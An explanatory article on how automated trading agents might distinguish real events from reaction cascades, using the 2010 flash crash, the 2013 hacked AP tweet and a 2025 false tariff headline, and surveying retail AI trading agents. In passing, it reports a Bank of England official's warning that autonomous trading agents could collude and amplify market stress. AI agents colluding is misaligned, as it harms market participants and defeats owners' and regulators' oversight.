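# How automated agents can tell real events from cascades of other agents' reactions

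## What the question is and why a price alone does not answer it

Automated agents are computer programs that observe some part of the world and act on it without a person approving each step. Banks and funds use them to trade, network operators use them to route traffic, and grid operators use them to match electricity supply to demand. Many agents usually share one market or network, so each sees the effects of the others' actions mixed in with everything else that happens. When an agent sees a sudden change, it has to judge whether the cause is an event in the world or other agents reacting to one another. The problem is easiest to explain for a financial market.

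Suppose a drug company's shares are trading at $100, then fall 5% in four minutes. An agent that holds the shares has seen only the fall. Four different sequences of events could have caused it.

| Cause | What happened | Where the price tends to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A true event | The regulator rejected the company's main drug | $95 |
| A true event enlarged by reactions | The regulator delayed a minor drug, and many programs then sold because the price was falling | $99 |
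| A false report | A forged press release announced a rejection | $100 |
| No event | A pension fund sold an ordinary amount in a quiet hour, and other programs sold after it | $100 |

The right-hand column tracks the share's fundamental value (what it is worth given the facts about the company), not its current price. At the four-minute mark, the price is $95 in every row.

An external event, such as a default, a storm or a policy decision, is a change in the world that would have happened however the agents responded. A reaction cascade is a series of actions in which each agent responds mainly to what other agents have just done. The two often occur together, as with the delayed drug, so the useful question is often how much of the fall each explains.

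False reports are hard to classify under these definitions. The publication of the forged press release counts as an external event, because it would have happened whatever the traders did next. But the shareholder cares about the drug itself. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House moved the whole US stock market. The traders who sold were responding to a real message about explosions that had not happened.

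### How a sale moves a price

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the prices at which people and programs are offering to buy (bids) or sell (offers) and the number of shares at each price. A trade happens when someone accepts one of those prices. Suppose the bids for the drug company are 5,000 shares at $100 and 8,000 at $99. A program that must sell 2,000 shares at once sells them all at $100, and the price does not change. If the bids were instead 500 shares at $100, 500 at $99, 500 at $97 and 1,000 at $95, the same order would use up the first three bids and half of the last. The latest price would then be $95, even though nothing about the company had changed and the seller had done nothing unusual.

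The two order books differ in liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far. Price impact is the change in price that a given amount of buying or selling causes. This order had no price impact in the first book and moved the price by $5 in the second.

Many of the bids and offers near the current price come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and profit from the small gap between the two prices. A serious risk for them is trading with a customer who knows more than they do. If the regulator has just rejected the drug, anyone who sells to a market maker at $100 passes the loss on to it. A market maker that meets a burst of unexplained selling therefore faces the same question as the agent that holds the shares, and it can easily protect itself by lowering, shrinking or withdrawing its bids. Doubt about the cause of a fall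 can thus reduce the bids in the order book, so that the next sale moves the price further.

Software makes many trading decisions. In algorithmic trading, programs choose the timing, price or size of orders. Some split a large sale into small pieces over several hours, some act as market makers, and some buy whatever has been rising and sell whatever has been falling. A stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level, is a very simple program of the last kind. It takes the price as input and changes the price when it acts. Agents' actions thus return to them as input, which is called feedback.

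### Why the size of the fall does not reveal its cause

An agent has good reason to watch falling prices, because other traders may know something and their selling is often the first public sign of it. An agent that ignored prices and waited for the news would regularly be late. But other agents reason the same way, so some of the selling that looks informed comes from traders who were themselves reacting to the price.

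A little arithmetic shows how badly the two can mix. Let an external event, or a chance sale, push the price down by *x* percent. Suppose that for every 1% the price falls, agents who react to falls sell enough to push it down by a further *g* percent. The first reaction adds *gx*, the reaction to that adds *g*²*x*, and so on. If *g* is less than 1, the total fall is

*x* + *gx* + *g*²*x* + … = *x* / (1 − *g*).

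A total fall of 5% could then come from bad news worth 5% and no reactions (*g* = 0), news worth 2.5% with *g* = 0.5, news worth 1% with *g* = 0.8, or a chance sale worth 0.25% with *g* = 0.95. The agent observes only the total, which is not enough to determine both the size of the initial fall and *g*. If *g* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it, such as buyers who find the shares cheap or an exchange that halts trading.

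The agent also cannot measure *g* once, on a calm day, and keep using that value. *g* is how much agents sell in response to a 1% fall, multiplied by how far each million dollars of selling moves the price. The second quantity, price impact, rises when market makers withdraw. If *g* is 0.4 in ordinary conditions, reactions enlarge a shock by a factor of about 1.7. If price impact then doubles while the agents behave as before, *g* becomes 0.8 and the factor becomes 5.

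This crude model leaves out the traders who buy when prices fall, who keep *g* low on most days, and it treats every reaction as equally fast. A richer model would not close the gap in the agent's knowledge, because it would have more unknowns to fit to the same price. A fall without news tends to reverse, so the price after an hour is far better evidence than the price after four minutes, but by the time an hour has passed, the agent has already sold or missed its chance to.

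### Sales that are real but carry little news

Forced sales are the hardest cases to classify. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, $80 million of it bought with borrowed money, and its lender limits the fund's holdings to five times the fund's own capital. If the shares fall 5%, the holdings are worth $95 million and the fund's capital shrinks from $20 million to $15 million. The limit is now $75 million, so the fund must sell $20 million of shares, about a fifth of what it has left, even if its managers think the shares are cheap.

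Such a sale is real and moves the price, so an agent that needs cash the same afternoon has to take it into account. But it provides very little information about the drug company. Whether it counts as an external event depends on what forced it. If the fund's investors withdrew their money for reasons unrelated to the market, the first sale would have happened whatever other traders did, and it is an external event with almost no bearing on fundamental value. If an earlier fall in the price forced it, as in the example, it is part of a reaction cascade. The agent therefore has to find out both whether the trigger lay outside the market and whether it changed what the asset is worth. These answers can differ, as with the large automated sale described in accounts of the 2010 flash crash.

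The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the November minutes of the body that watches for risks to the UK financial system, describes a sharp fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections. Investors were reassessing the scale, pace and cost of AI investment, and some hedge funds then enlarged the fall by selling to reduce their borrowing. This is about as clear a case as real markets offer of reactions enlarging a change of view about value. The committee also pointed to South Korea, where leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise investors a multiple of the market's daily return, appear to have deepened falls in share prices. A fund that promises double the return holds $200 of shares for each $100 of its investors' money. After a 5% fall it holds $190 against $90, and must sell $10 to get back to double. This fixed rule makes the fund sell after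 every fall and buy after every rise, regardless of what the companies are worth.

A cascade can also cause a real event. If enough depositors leave a sound bank because other depositors are leaving, the bank must sell assets at poor prices and takes a real loss. An agent that correctly saw no external event at the start of the run would be wrong to conclude that the bank's shares will recover.

### The two errors and who pays for them

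An agent can mistake a cascade for a real event and join it, or mistake a real event for a cascade and ignore it.

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 of the drug company's shares after the price has fallen from $100 to $95. If there was no event, and the agent sells at $95 and buys back when the price returns to $100, it loses $5,000 plus trading costs. The loss from the opposite error, holding the shares after a real event, depends on how much further the price will fall. If the regulator's decision justifies a price of $95, selling now would save nothing. If it justifies $90, holding loses another $5,000. Recognising a real event quickly is valuable only while the price is still adjusting, which is one reason traders spend so much to be early.

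Other people's losses follow a different pattern. An agent that joins a cascade adds its own sale to a thin order book, which lowers the price for everyone and may push an indebted fund over its lender's limit. The agent does not have to compensate anyone for this harm. An agent that ignores a real event does little harm to others as long as enough other traders respond, because their trades will move the price to a level that reflects the event. If most agents ignore it, savers keep buying shares at too high a price, and lenders keep accepting those shares as security for loans the shares no longer cover. Having all agents ignore prices would therefore be a poor remedy for cascades.

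A better classifier would not stop every agent from joining cascades. An agent that recognises a cascade early can profit from it by selling at $98 and buying back at $95. Joining is not an error for that agent, though it costs everyone else as much as ever. What an agent does when it recognises a cascade depends on its aims and on the limits that its owner and the exchange set for it.

### AI agents with trading accounts

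Trading programs have reacted to one another for decades, but in 2026 the general public gained access to agents built on language models, which read news and instructions in ordinary English and then act. In May the US online broker Robinhood began to let customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated accounts. By early July, its 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, according to The Information. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had such accounts and announced agents inside its own app that customers can set up without technical skill.

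Robinhood's most quoted figure is that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes the agents as "transacting" that often, but the count can include lookups as well as trades, because the tools include dozens of sources of market data. Across 150,000 accounts, the figure is about 200 uses per account per day, which is consistent with programs that check prices far more often than they trade. Those accounts belong to roughly half a percent of Robinhood's customers. The new in-app agents can spend only the money in their dedicated account, and the customer must approve each trade unless they turn that requirement off.

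Numbers this small are unlikely to move a large market, but the design gives many agents the same inputs. In the demonstration that Roberts saw, a customer chose among three models from two companies, and the cheapest was free until the end of the year. Agents that run on the same model may well react alike, so their agreement may be weaker evidence of a real event. Robinhood also announced add-on data services, including one that follows investors' sentiment and positioning and another that detects shares gaining attention in online chatter. An agent that subscribes to these services receives data on other traders' reactions and may mistake it for news. Roberts raises the hypothetical possibility of agents moving into or out of an asset together.

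Financial firms also use agents widely but give them little independence. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator. About 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, from payments to customer service, so the share of firms that let such agents trade could be much lower.

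AI safety researchers had described the danger before the products arrived. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, treats feedback loops as one of several destabilising dynamics and illustrates them with the 2010 flash crash.

Central bankers have moved towards the same concern within about a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. He named herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, as a potential risk, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* states that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly",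 and that the committee asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

In June Sarah Breeden, another member of the committee, argued in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents could amplify volatility in stressed markets by responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that "could change quickly". By November Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

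In November, the committee's position was that use of AI agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. The Bank of England attributed that autumn's amplified price falls to indebted funds and leveraged products, not to language models. It is worried about what happens as agents gain authority and speed. Even agents that do exactly what their owners intend could respond in the same way to the same information, move deposits and investments faster, and leave firms and authorities less time to react. A firm that tests only whether its own agent follows instructions would not detect this problem, because it would arise from how the agents respond to one another.

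## Two cases: the 2010 flash crash and the false White House report of 2013

US share prices fell suddenly on 6 May 2010 and 23 April 2013, and recovered within minutes both times. Regulators, researchers and journalists later reconstructed the two falls in enough detail to work out what an agent could have known at each moment. All times are US Eastern.

### 6 May 2010 by the clock

The E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, led the 2010 fall. Traders use it to bet on the whole market or to protect against losses on shares they own. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. The E-mini trades only on one exchange, which CME Group runs in Chicago. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange publishes every trade and the number of contracts available at the ten best buy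 prices and the ten best sell prices, but does not identify the traders.

The official account is a joint staff report from two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues quote the findings at length.

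Markets were weak from the open. Greece's debt crisis had led to violence in Athens the day before, and CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th* (2010) also mentions fears of a second US recession. By early afternoon the sell side of the E-mini order book was more than twice as deep as the buy side, according to the court document in BrokeAndBroker's *Full Text Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao*. An agent could see the Greek news and the thin bids. It could infer that a large sale would move the price further than usual, but it could not infer that such a sale was coming.

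At 2:32 the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

Other traders could not see this order because the program sold in small pieces and the total was private, as CME Group (2010) pointed out in its reply to the official findings. An agent watching at 2:35 saw a falling price and rising volume, but could not tell one very large seller from many small ones. The regulators needed trading records to identify a firm that had only sold between 2:32 and 2:51 (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*).

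At first, some of the contracts went to investors who meant to keep them and others to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and rarely hold much for long. A third group, arbitrageurs, bought E-minis and at the same moment sold either the SPY, a fund that tracks the same index on the stock exchanges, or the individual shares. Their trades carried the selling pressure from futures into shares. An agent that saw the E-mini and the SPY fall together might have wrongly taken one as confirmation of the other. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that orders for the SPY began to shift seven to eight milliseconds after each change in the E-mini's price.

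About ten minutes into the sale, the high-frequency traders began selling hard to reduce what they had bought, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010). They also rapidly bought and resold contracts among themselves. This raised volume, and Waddell & Reed's program responded by selling faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:28 the broad market fell 5–6%. (The better-known figure of about 1,000 points, or 9%, for the Dow Jones index includes losses from earlier in the day.) By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

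The Economist reported from the official findings that some of the firms that withdrew feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. They treated the fall in prices as possible evidence of an external event, and their withdrawal made the fall worse. An agent in their position could see that the Greek news was hours old, that nothing new explained a 5% loss, and that bids were vanishing while trading was at its busiest. None of this ruled out a real event, since market makers also withdraw when there is one. But the empty order book showed that the latest price reflected the lack of bids at that moment more than anyone's opinion of what US companies were worth.

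At 2:45:28 CME's system paused E-mini trading for five seconds, as it does when a run of stop-loss orders would push the price too far at once. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but could not trade. The contract had reached its low of 1,056 index points. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. An agent could not learn from the pause why the market had fallen, but it could learn something from the fact that buyers returned afterward although no one had confirmed or denied any news.

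The trouble in individual shares got worse after the index had started to recover. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15. Accenture, a consulting company that had traded near $40 at 2:46, sold for one cent at 2:47:54 by CME's clock and was back near $40 within minutes. One trade in Apple took place at almost $100,000 a share. These trades happened because some market makers kept placeholder quotes far from the real price and never expected anyone to accept them. Once the real bids had gone, a customer's stop-loss order could be filled at the placeholder price. An agent could have rejected such prices without knowing what caused the crash, because no news could have made Accenture nearly worthless while the index was rising.

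Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Nasdaq announced it would cancel trades beyond that threshold. If an agent had bought Accenture at one cent and resold it at $30, an exchange might have cancelled the purchase and let the sale stand, leaving the agent owing shares it did not have. CME cancelled no futures trades, so anyone who sold E-minis at 1,056 kept the loss. The E-mini was close to its earlier level again by 2:55 according to Aldrich and colleagues, and by 3:08 according to the regulators.

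### Volume mistaken for liquidity

Tying a sale to trading volume is sensible in ordinary conditions because a busy market usually has more buyers. Waddell & Reed's program used volume as a stand-in for liquidity.

The two diverge when the same contracts keep changing hands. If one program sells 100 contracts to a second, which sells them to a third, volume is 200, but only one trader holds the contracts at the end, and that trader may also want to sell them. On 6 May volume more than tripled as the bids disappeared. The volumes in the table come from CME Group, and the last column gives the selling rate that a 9% target implies.

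| Five minutes from | E-minis traded | 9% of volume, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | 73,880 | about 1,330 |
| 2:35 | 161,723 | about 2,910 |
| 2:40 | 247,653 | about 4,460 |
| 2:45 | 276,094 | about 4,970 |

Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts that were responsible for more than a quarter of trading volume on the day of the 2010 flash crash, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Adding the slower market makers brings the total to no more than 6,000. At the rate for 2:40, Waddell & Reed's program could have sold that many in under a minute and a half. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the contracts that long-term investors did not want, and many were selling shares to offset them.

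The program's rule also let its own sales raise its target. Suppose that fast traders resell each contract *k* times before a lasting buyer takes it. Each contract the program sells then adds 1 + *k* to volume. If unrelated trading contributes *V* contracts a minute and the program sells *S* in one minute, its target for the next minute is

0.09 × (*V* + (1 + *k*)*S*).

With no reselling, sales settle at about 10% of *V*. They settle at about 20% of *V* with *k* = 5 and about 47% with *k* = 8. If *k* is above roughly 10, they keep growing until the order runs out. The real *k* is unknown and must have changed from minute to minute. But whenever sales settle, they are exactly 9% of total volume, so an engineer who monitored only the program's share of trading would see the intended figure throughout and find nothing wrong.

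Other agents could also misread the volume. Much of the trading came from programs passing on contracts they did not want, but a steep fall on heavy trading looks as if many people have learned something. Only the exchange could see who held what, but any agent could see that buyers were bidding for fewer contracts as volume rose. A seller that also checked the bids, or had a minimum price, would have slowed down.

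### The dispute over what caused the crash

The regulators blamed the combination of a nervous, thin market and one very large sale carried out without regard to price. On this account, the crash involved both an outside event and a cascade of reactions. Waddell & Reed's decision to sell came from outside the cascade and carried little news about the value of US companies. But the pace of the sale depended on what other traders were doing, so from 2:32 onwards the selling program was part of the feedback.

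CME Group objected that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. More than half of it went through while the market was rising. These figures are compatible with the official ones, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when the price turned. The percentages are a weak defence because they measure the order against the same inflated volume that misled the program. The timing is a better argument. The market rose while the program sold another 40,000 contracts, so the order cannot have been enough by itself to cause a crash, and conditions on the buying side must have mattered a great deal. CME also had a stake in the answer, because the fall began on its exchange.

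The data firm Nanex went further and argued that the seller, Waddell & Reed, had submitted only offers that waited for a buyer, never orders that would trade immediately. That claim is hard to maintain because the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained Waddell & Reed's trading data and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

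Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders had behaved differently on the day of the crash. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading on the three previous days, classing those that bought and sold steadily while holding little as intermediaries, and the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. Then they compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, both on ordinary days and during the crash. Ordinary market makers changed their trading pattern during the crash.

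This result shows that the fast traders did not suddenly change their behaviour, but not how much they added to the fall. A trading rule that is harmless in a deep market can do a lot of harm in a thin one. Shortly before the pause, these accounts quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further. The data cover only completed trades, so the study cannot show who cancelled their bids. The study also does not independently support the regulators' account of E-mini trading, because that account relied partly on an early version of the study and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

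In April 2015, US authorities charged another suspect, the London-based trader Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a little above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded. On 6 May 2010 it ran for over four hours in total and changed its orders more than 81,000 times. The orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and had to pay more than $38 million.

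Many automated systems compare total sell orders with total buy orders in the order book and expect prices to fall if sell orders are much larger, as the federal court in Chicago noted in its *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016). On 6 May, the imbalance reflected both real caution among buyers and Sarao's fake orders, and an agent that noticed it had no direct way to separate the two.

Those orders may have contributed little to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues estimated that adding 2,400 sell orders at the price levels Sarao typically used would lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The crash was about 500 basis points. The court's findings imply a larger but still small effect. While the program was running, the price fell on average by slightly more than the smallest possible step, or about two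 basis points. Sarao also cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and removing false sell orders should, if anything, have raised the price.

FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* adds that Sarao did the same thing on many other days without a crash. This argument is weaker than it looks, because it would also excuse Waddell & Reed. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* observes that such firms may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. A routine action can still contribute to a rare outcome when other conditions are unusually bad. Aldrich and colleagues concede that no one could now disprove that enough programs were watching orders far from the current price and left the market because of them.

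Critics often attack a stronger claim about Sarao's role than the authorities made. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he contributed to an imbalance, which in turn contributed to the conditions for the crash. Its head of enforcement, Aitan Goelman, called him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance, as quoted in Huffington Post's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015). Sarao's admission is weak evidence, since he made it in a settlement that also barred him from publicly disputing the findings. The official report's omission of spoofing is no evidence in his favour. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said that investigators had the entire order book but did not look for spoofing, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015).

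Aldrich and colleagues favor the regulators' explanation. In their simulation, a large sale in similar conditions produces a crash without any news. But they also found a fault that the standard account leaves out. From about the start of the crash, reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled late, and the recovery started right afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because their data had stopped making sense, or the reports may have been late only because trading was so fast. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

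They also doubt how much the five-second pause achieved. CME credits it with giving buyers time to return. The pause may have stopped the fall, but for about eight minutes afterwards, orders for the SPY on Nasdaq stopped responding to the E-mini at all, and for roughly three minutes the two prices differed, at times by five index points or more.

Economists have proposed other mechanisms. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists several, including Giovanni Cespa and Thierry Foucault's argument that when liquidity falls, prices become less informative, so traders provide even less liquidity. This mechanism fits the withdrawal of bids well and is compatible with almost any initial trigger. Statisticians have also tried to use the timing of orders to estimate how much of the trading was a reaction to earlier trading.

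The most plausible explanation is that a big sale hit a market with few buyers, and that the reactions of other programs caused most of the fall. Sarao's part was probably small. An agent at 2:45 did not need to know who started the fall or what enlarged it, because none of the rival explanations involves news that made US companies worth 5% less.

### 23 April 2013 by the clock

At 1:07:50 p.m., hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a major news agency, posted this message: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, later claimed responsibility. The takeover came after phishing attempts to get passwords from people on AP's corporate network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013).

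An agent that could read the message had good reasons to believe it, because AP was a trusted source and earlier hoaxes had usually come from newly created accounts. But at that moment no other news outlet had reported an explosion in one of the most closely watched buildings in the world. The wording was also slightly off. Emmett Kilduff, who ran the analytics firm Eagle Intel, pointed out that AP would have written "President Obama" or "Obama" and that the capital letters were unusual, according to a news-agency report carried by Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine. The lack of other reports was the better clue, since a more careful forger could have copied AP's style.

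Many trading firms already had software that read the news. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold versions of their articles with each important word scored as good or bad news, so that a program could add up the scores. Gandel (2013) reports in *Tweet Retreat* that the company Streambase had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009. A few weeks before the hoax, the SEC had said that companies could make important announcements on social media, which gave traders another reason to watch Twitter.

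Accounts differ on whether these systems started the selling. The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that it happened almost instantly: Dataminr, a company that scans Twitter for its clients, picked up words such as "explosion" and "White House" and sent an alert, and the clients' software then sold. Eric Hunsader of Nanex disagreed, concluding that people made the first trades and that programs that follow the market then joined in. He told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas programs respond to data within milliseconds, and that most programs were written for scheduled news such as the monthly jobs figures.

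A program that trades directly on keywords would certainly react in less than fifteen seconds, but an alert that passes through another company could take that long, as could a program that waits to see whether the price moves. The human-first account is therefore likely but not proven. Either way, many of the programs that sold were probably reacting to other traders' sales and would have sold in the same way if the report had been true.

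The fall lasted about three minutes. Stop-loss orders added to it, and market makers withdrew their bids. Hunsader said that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. By "volume" he presumably meant orders waiting in the book, because the number of shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange soared, according to the International Business Times.

An agent that followed only prices would have seen shares and oil fall while government bonds rose, as happens when real news frightens investors. This pattern was not evidence that the report was true, because traders in all these markets had seen the same tweet or were watching one another. But it did suggest that there was a message to look for.

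Dataminr warned its clients at 1:11 that someone had probably hacked the account. It cited a tweet from a reporter who was in the White House basement and so in a position to know. AP issued its own denial at 1:12. The Associated Press (2013) reported that shares, bonds and oil were trading close to their earlier prices by about 1:13. White House spokesman Jay Carney told reporters within minutes that the president was fine.

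Prices had already begun to recover when Dataminr's warning went out, so some buyers must have already decided that the report was false, or that the market had fallen too far even if it was true. An agent that held on until AP's denial would have avoided selling at the bottom but missed most of the chance to buy. Kilduff said Eagle Intel would have passed the tweet on, clearly labelled as a rumour. A client's program could then have taken a middle course, reducing its trading without selling everything.

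### How large the 2013 loss was

Press reports of the Dow's fall in those few minutes range from "more than 130 points" in CBS News' *Fake AP tweet sends stocks briefly plunging* to more than 150 in AP's market report. MPR News is the most useful source because it gives both ends of the fall, from 14,697 to 14,554, which is a drop of 143 points, or just under 1%. This matches the Reuters figure of 143.5 points in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The other figures probably differ because of rounding and different starting points.

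The headline loss of $136.5 billion is for the S&P 500. Reuters multiplied the index's 0.93% fall by the total value of its companies, about $14.6 trillion, and the "$140 billion" in other reports is the same figure rounded. It is how much less all the shares would have been worth at the lowest price, but only a tiny part of them traded at that price. A fund that sold $1 million of shares at the bottom and bought them back after the recovery lost about $9,300 plus trading costs, and whoever bought from it gained about as much. Hunsader thought nobody had lost heavily, though many had lost a little.

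Newsday reported that the S&P 500 fell and recovered in about five seconds, which does not fit the other evidence. A three-minute fall starting at 1:07:50 would have reached its low at around 1:11. This is consistent with prices just starting to recover when Dataminr sent its warning and being back to normal by 1:13.

### Which checks would have helped

In 2010 an agent searching for a report that explained the fall would have found none. This was weak evidence of a cascade, because informed traders often sell before the news is public. The agent could get stronger evidence only from the order book, where bids were disappearing as trading grew. In 2013 the order book could show that reactions were enlarging the fall, but not whether a bomb had gone off. To find that out, an agent needed to hear from someone at the White House, or at least from a second news organisation with its own reporters.

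| | 6 May 2010 | 23 April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| What set off the fall | Most likely a $4.1 billion sale in a thin market | A false report from AP's hacked account |
| New report to check | None | One, from a normally reliable source |
| Change in fundamental value | None that explains the fall | None |
| Size of the rapid fall | 5–6% in about four and a half minutes | About 1% in about three minutes |
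| Recovery | Index within about 10 to 25 minutes, some shares disorderly until 3:00 | Within about five minutes of the tweet |
| How reactions enlarged it | Fast traders resold contracts, the seller's program sped up, buyers withdrew | Trend-following programs and stop-loss orders sold, market makers withdrew |
| Misleading evidence | High volume, false sell orders, futures and shares falling together | A trusted name, shares and oil falling together |
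| Most useful check | Compare the bids still in the book with the volume traded | Look for a second report from someone on the scene |
| Check that would have told little | Verifying the source of a report | Measuring the depth of the order book |

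## Checking whether a report is true before acting on it

In 2013 the best clue that AP's message was false was that no other news organisation had reported an explosion. On 7 April 2025 the same check would have misled an agent, because several news organisations repeated a false report within minutes.

### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

US shares had been falling since President Trump announced broad tariffs on 2 April. At about 8:30 on Monday 7 April, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide what the president would decide. Shortly after 10 o'clock, a headline began to circulate in which Hassett supposedly said that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.

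The times below come mainly from CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) and Czopek's PolitiFact fact-check, *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (2025). Hammer Capital, which had roughly 1,000 followers, and Walter Bloomberg, which had about 850,000, are anonymous accounts on X. Walter Bloomberg has no connection with Bloomberg News, though it often repeats that company's headlines.

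| Time (Eastern) | What happened | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Hassett gives a noncommittal answer on television | Hassett |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb | Unknown |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital posts the headline | "Trading desks", by its own later account |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg posts the same words | Another X account, and the rise in prices |
| 10:15 | A CNBC anchor reads the headline on air | CNBC would not say |
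| 10:19 | Reuters publishes it | CNBC |
| 10:33 | A CNBC reporter relays a denial | The White House press secretary |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X calls the report false | The White House |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its report | The White House's denial |

NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025), citing Dow Jones Market Data, puts the swing between 10:08 and 10:18 at $2.4 trillion. Like the $136.5 billion of 2013, this is a change in value on paper. According to Jones's *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'* (2025), the Dow went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then back to a loss of 629. The headline cannot explain the whole rise, because shares were already recovering from their early lows. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) reports that the S&P 500 ended the day down 0.2%.

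The people behind Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal that they judged the headline credible "given the market movement", according to Czopek. CNBC's anchors took up the headline because they were trying to explain the same movement. Rising prices made the headline more believable, and the headline then pushed prices higher, so the feedback involved newsrooms as well as trading.

Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that a CNBC employee put the headline on screen, mistakenly believing that colleagues had confirmed it. The New European traces the report further, to a small newswire called Benzinga and from there to Bloomberg's financial software. A program that only counted outlets would soon have found four, none of which is known to have had confirmation from Hassett or the White House. ForexLive, a website that covers currency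 markets, did better by warning at 10:14 that the headline was everywhere but its source was unclear.

Nobody has established who wrote the headline. Prices started to rise two minutes before the first known post, so traders may already have been sharing the headline privately. A screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note containing the headline also circulated, but the bank found no evidence that the note was authentic, NBC News reported.

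### The checks in order

An agent should start by tracing a report's provenance, the record of where the information came from and who passed it on, back to the person who is supposed to have seen the event or made the statement. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that verification is slow partly because the original source of a claim is often hard to find. On 7 April, however, an agent with a transcript of Hassett's interview that morning could have checked what he said in seconds, without finding out who wrote the headline. Hassett might have said something else in private later, but a garbled quotation would have been the likelier explanation for the headline.

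Publication times can also show that a post did not come from its claimed source. Hammer Capital told NBC News that it had reacted to reports by CNBC and Reuters, but the Reuters headline it pointed to appeared nine minutes after its own post.

Once the agent has identified the source, it can check that the message is authentic, meaning that it came from that source. Both X accounts had a blue tick. The tick once meant that the company had verified the owner's identity, but X now sells it, as CNN explains. A program written under the old policy would have wrongly treated both owners' identities as verified.

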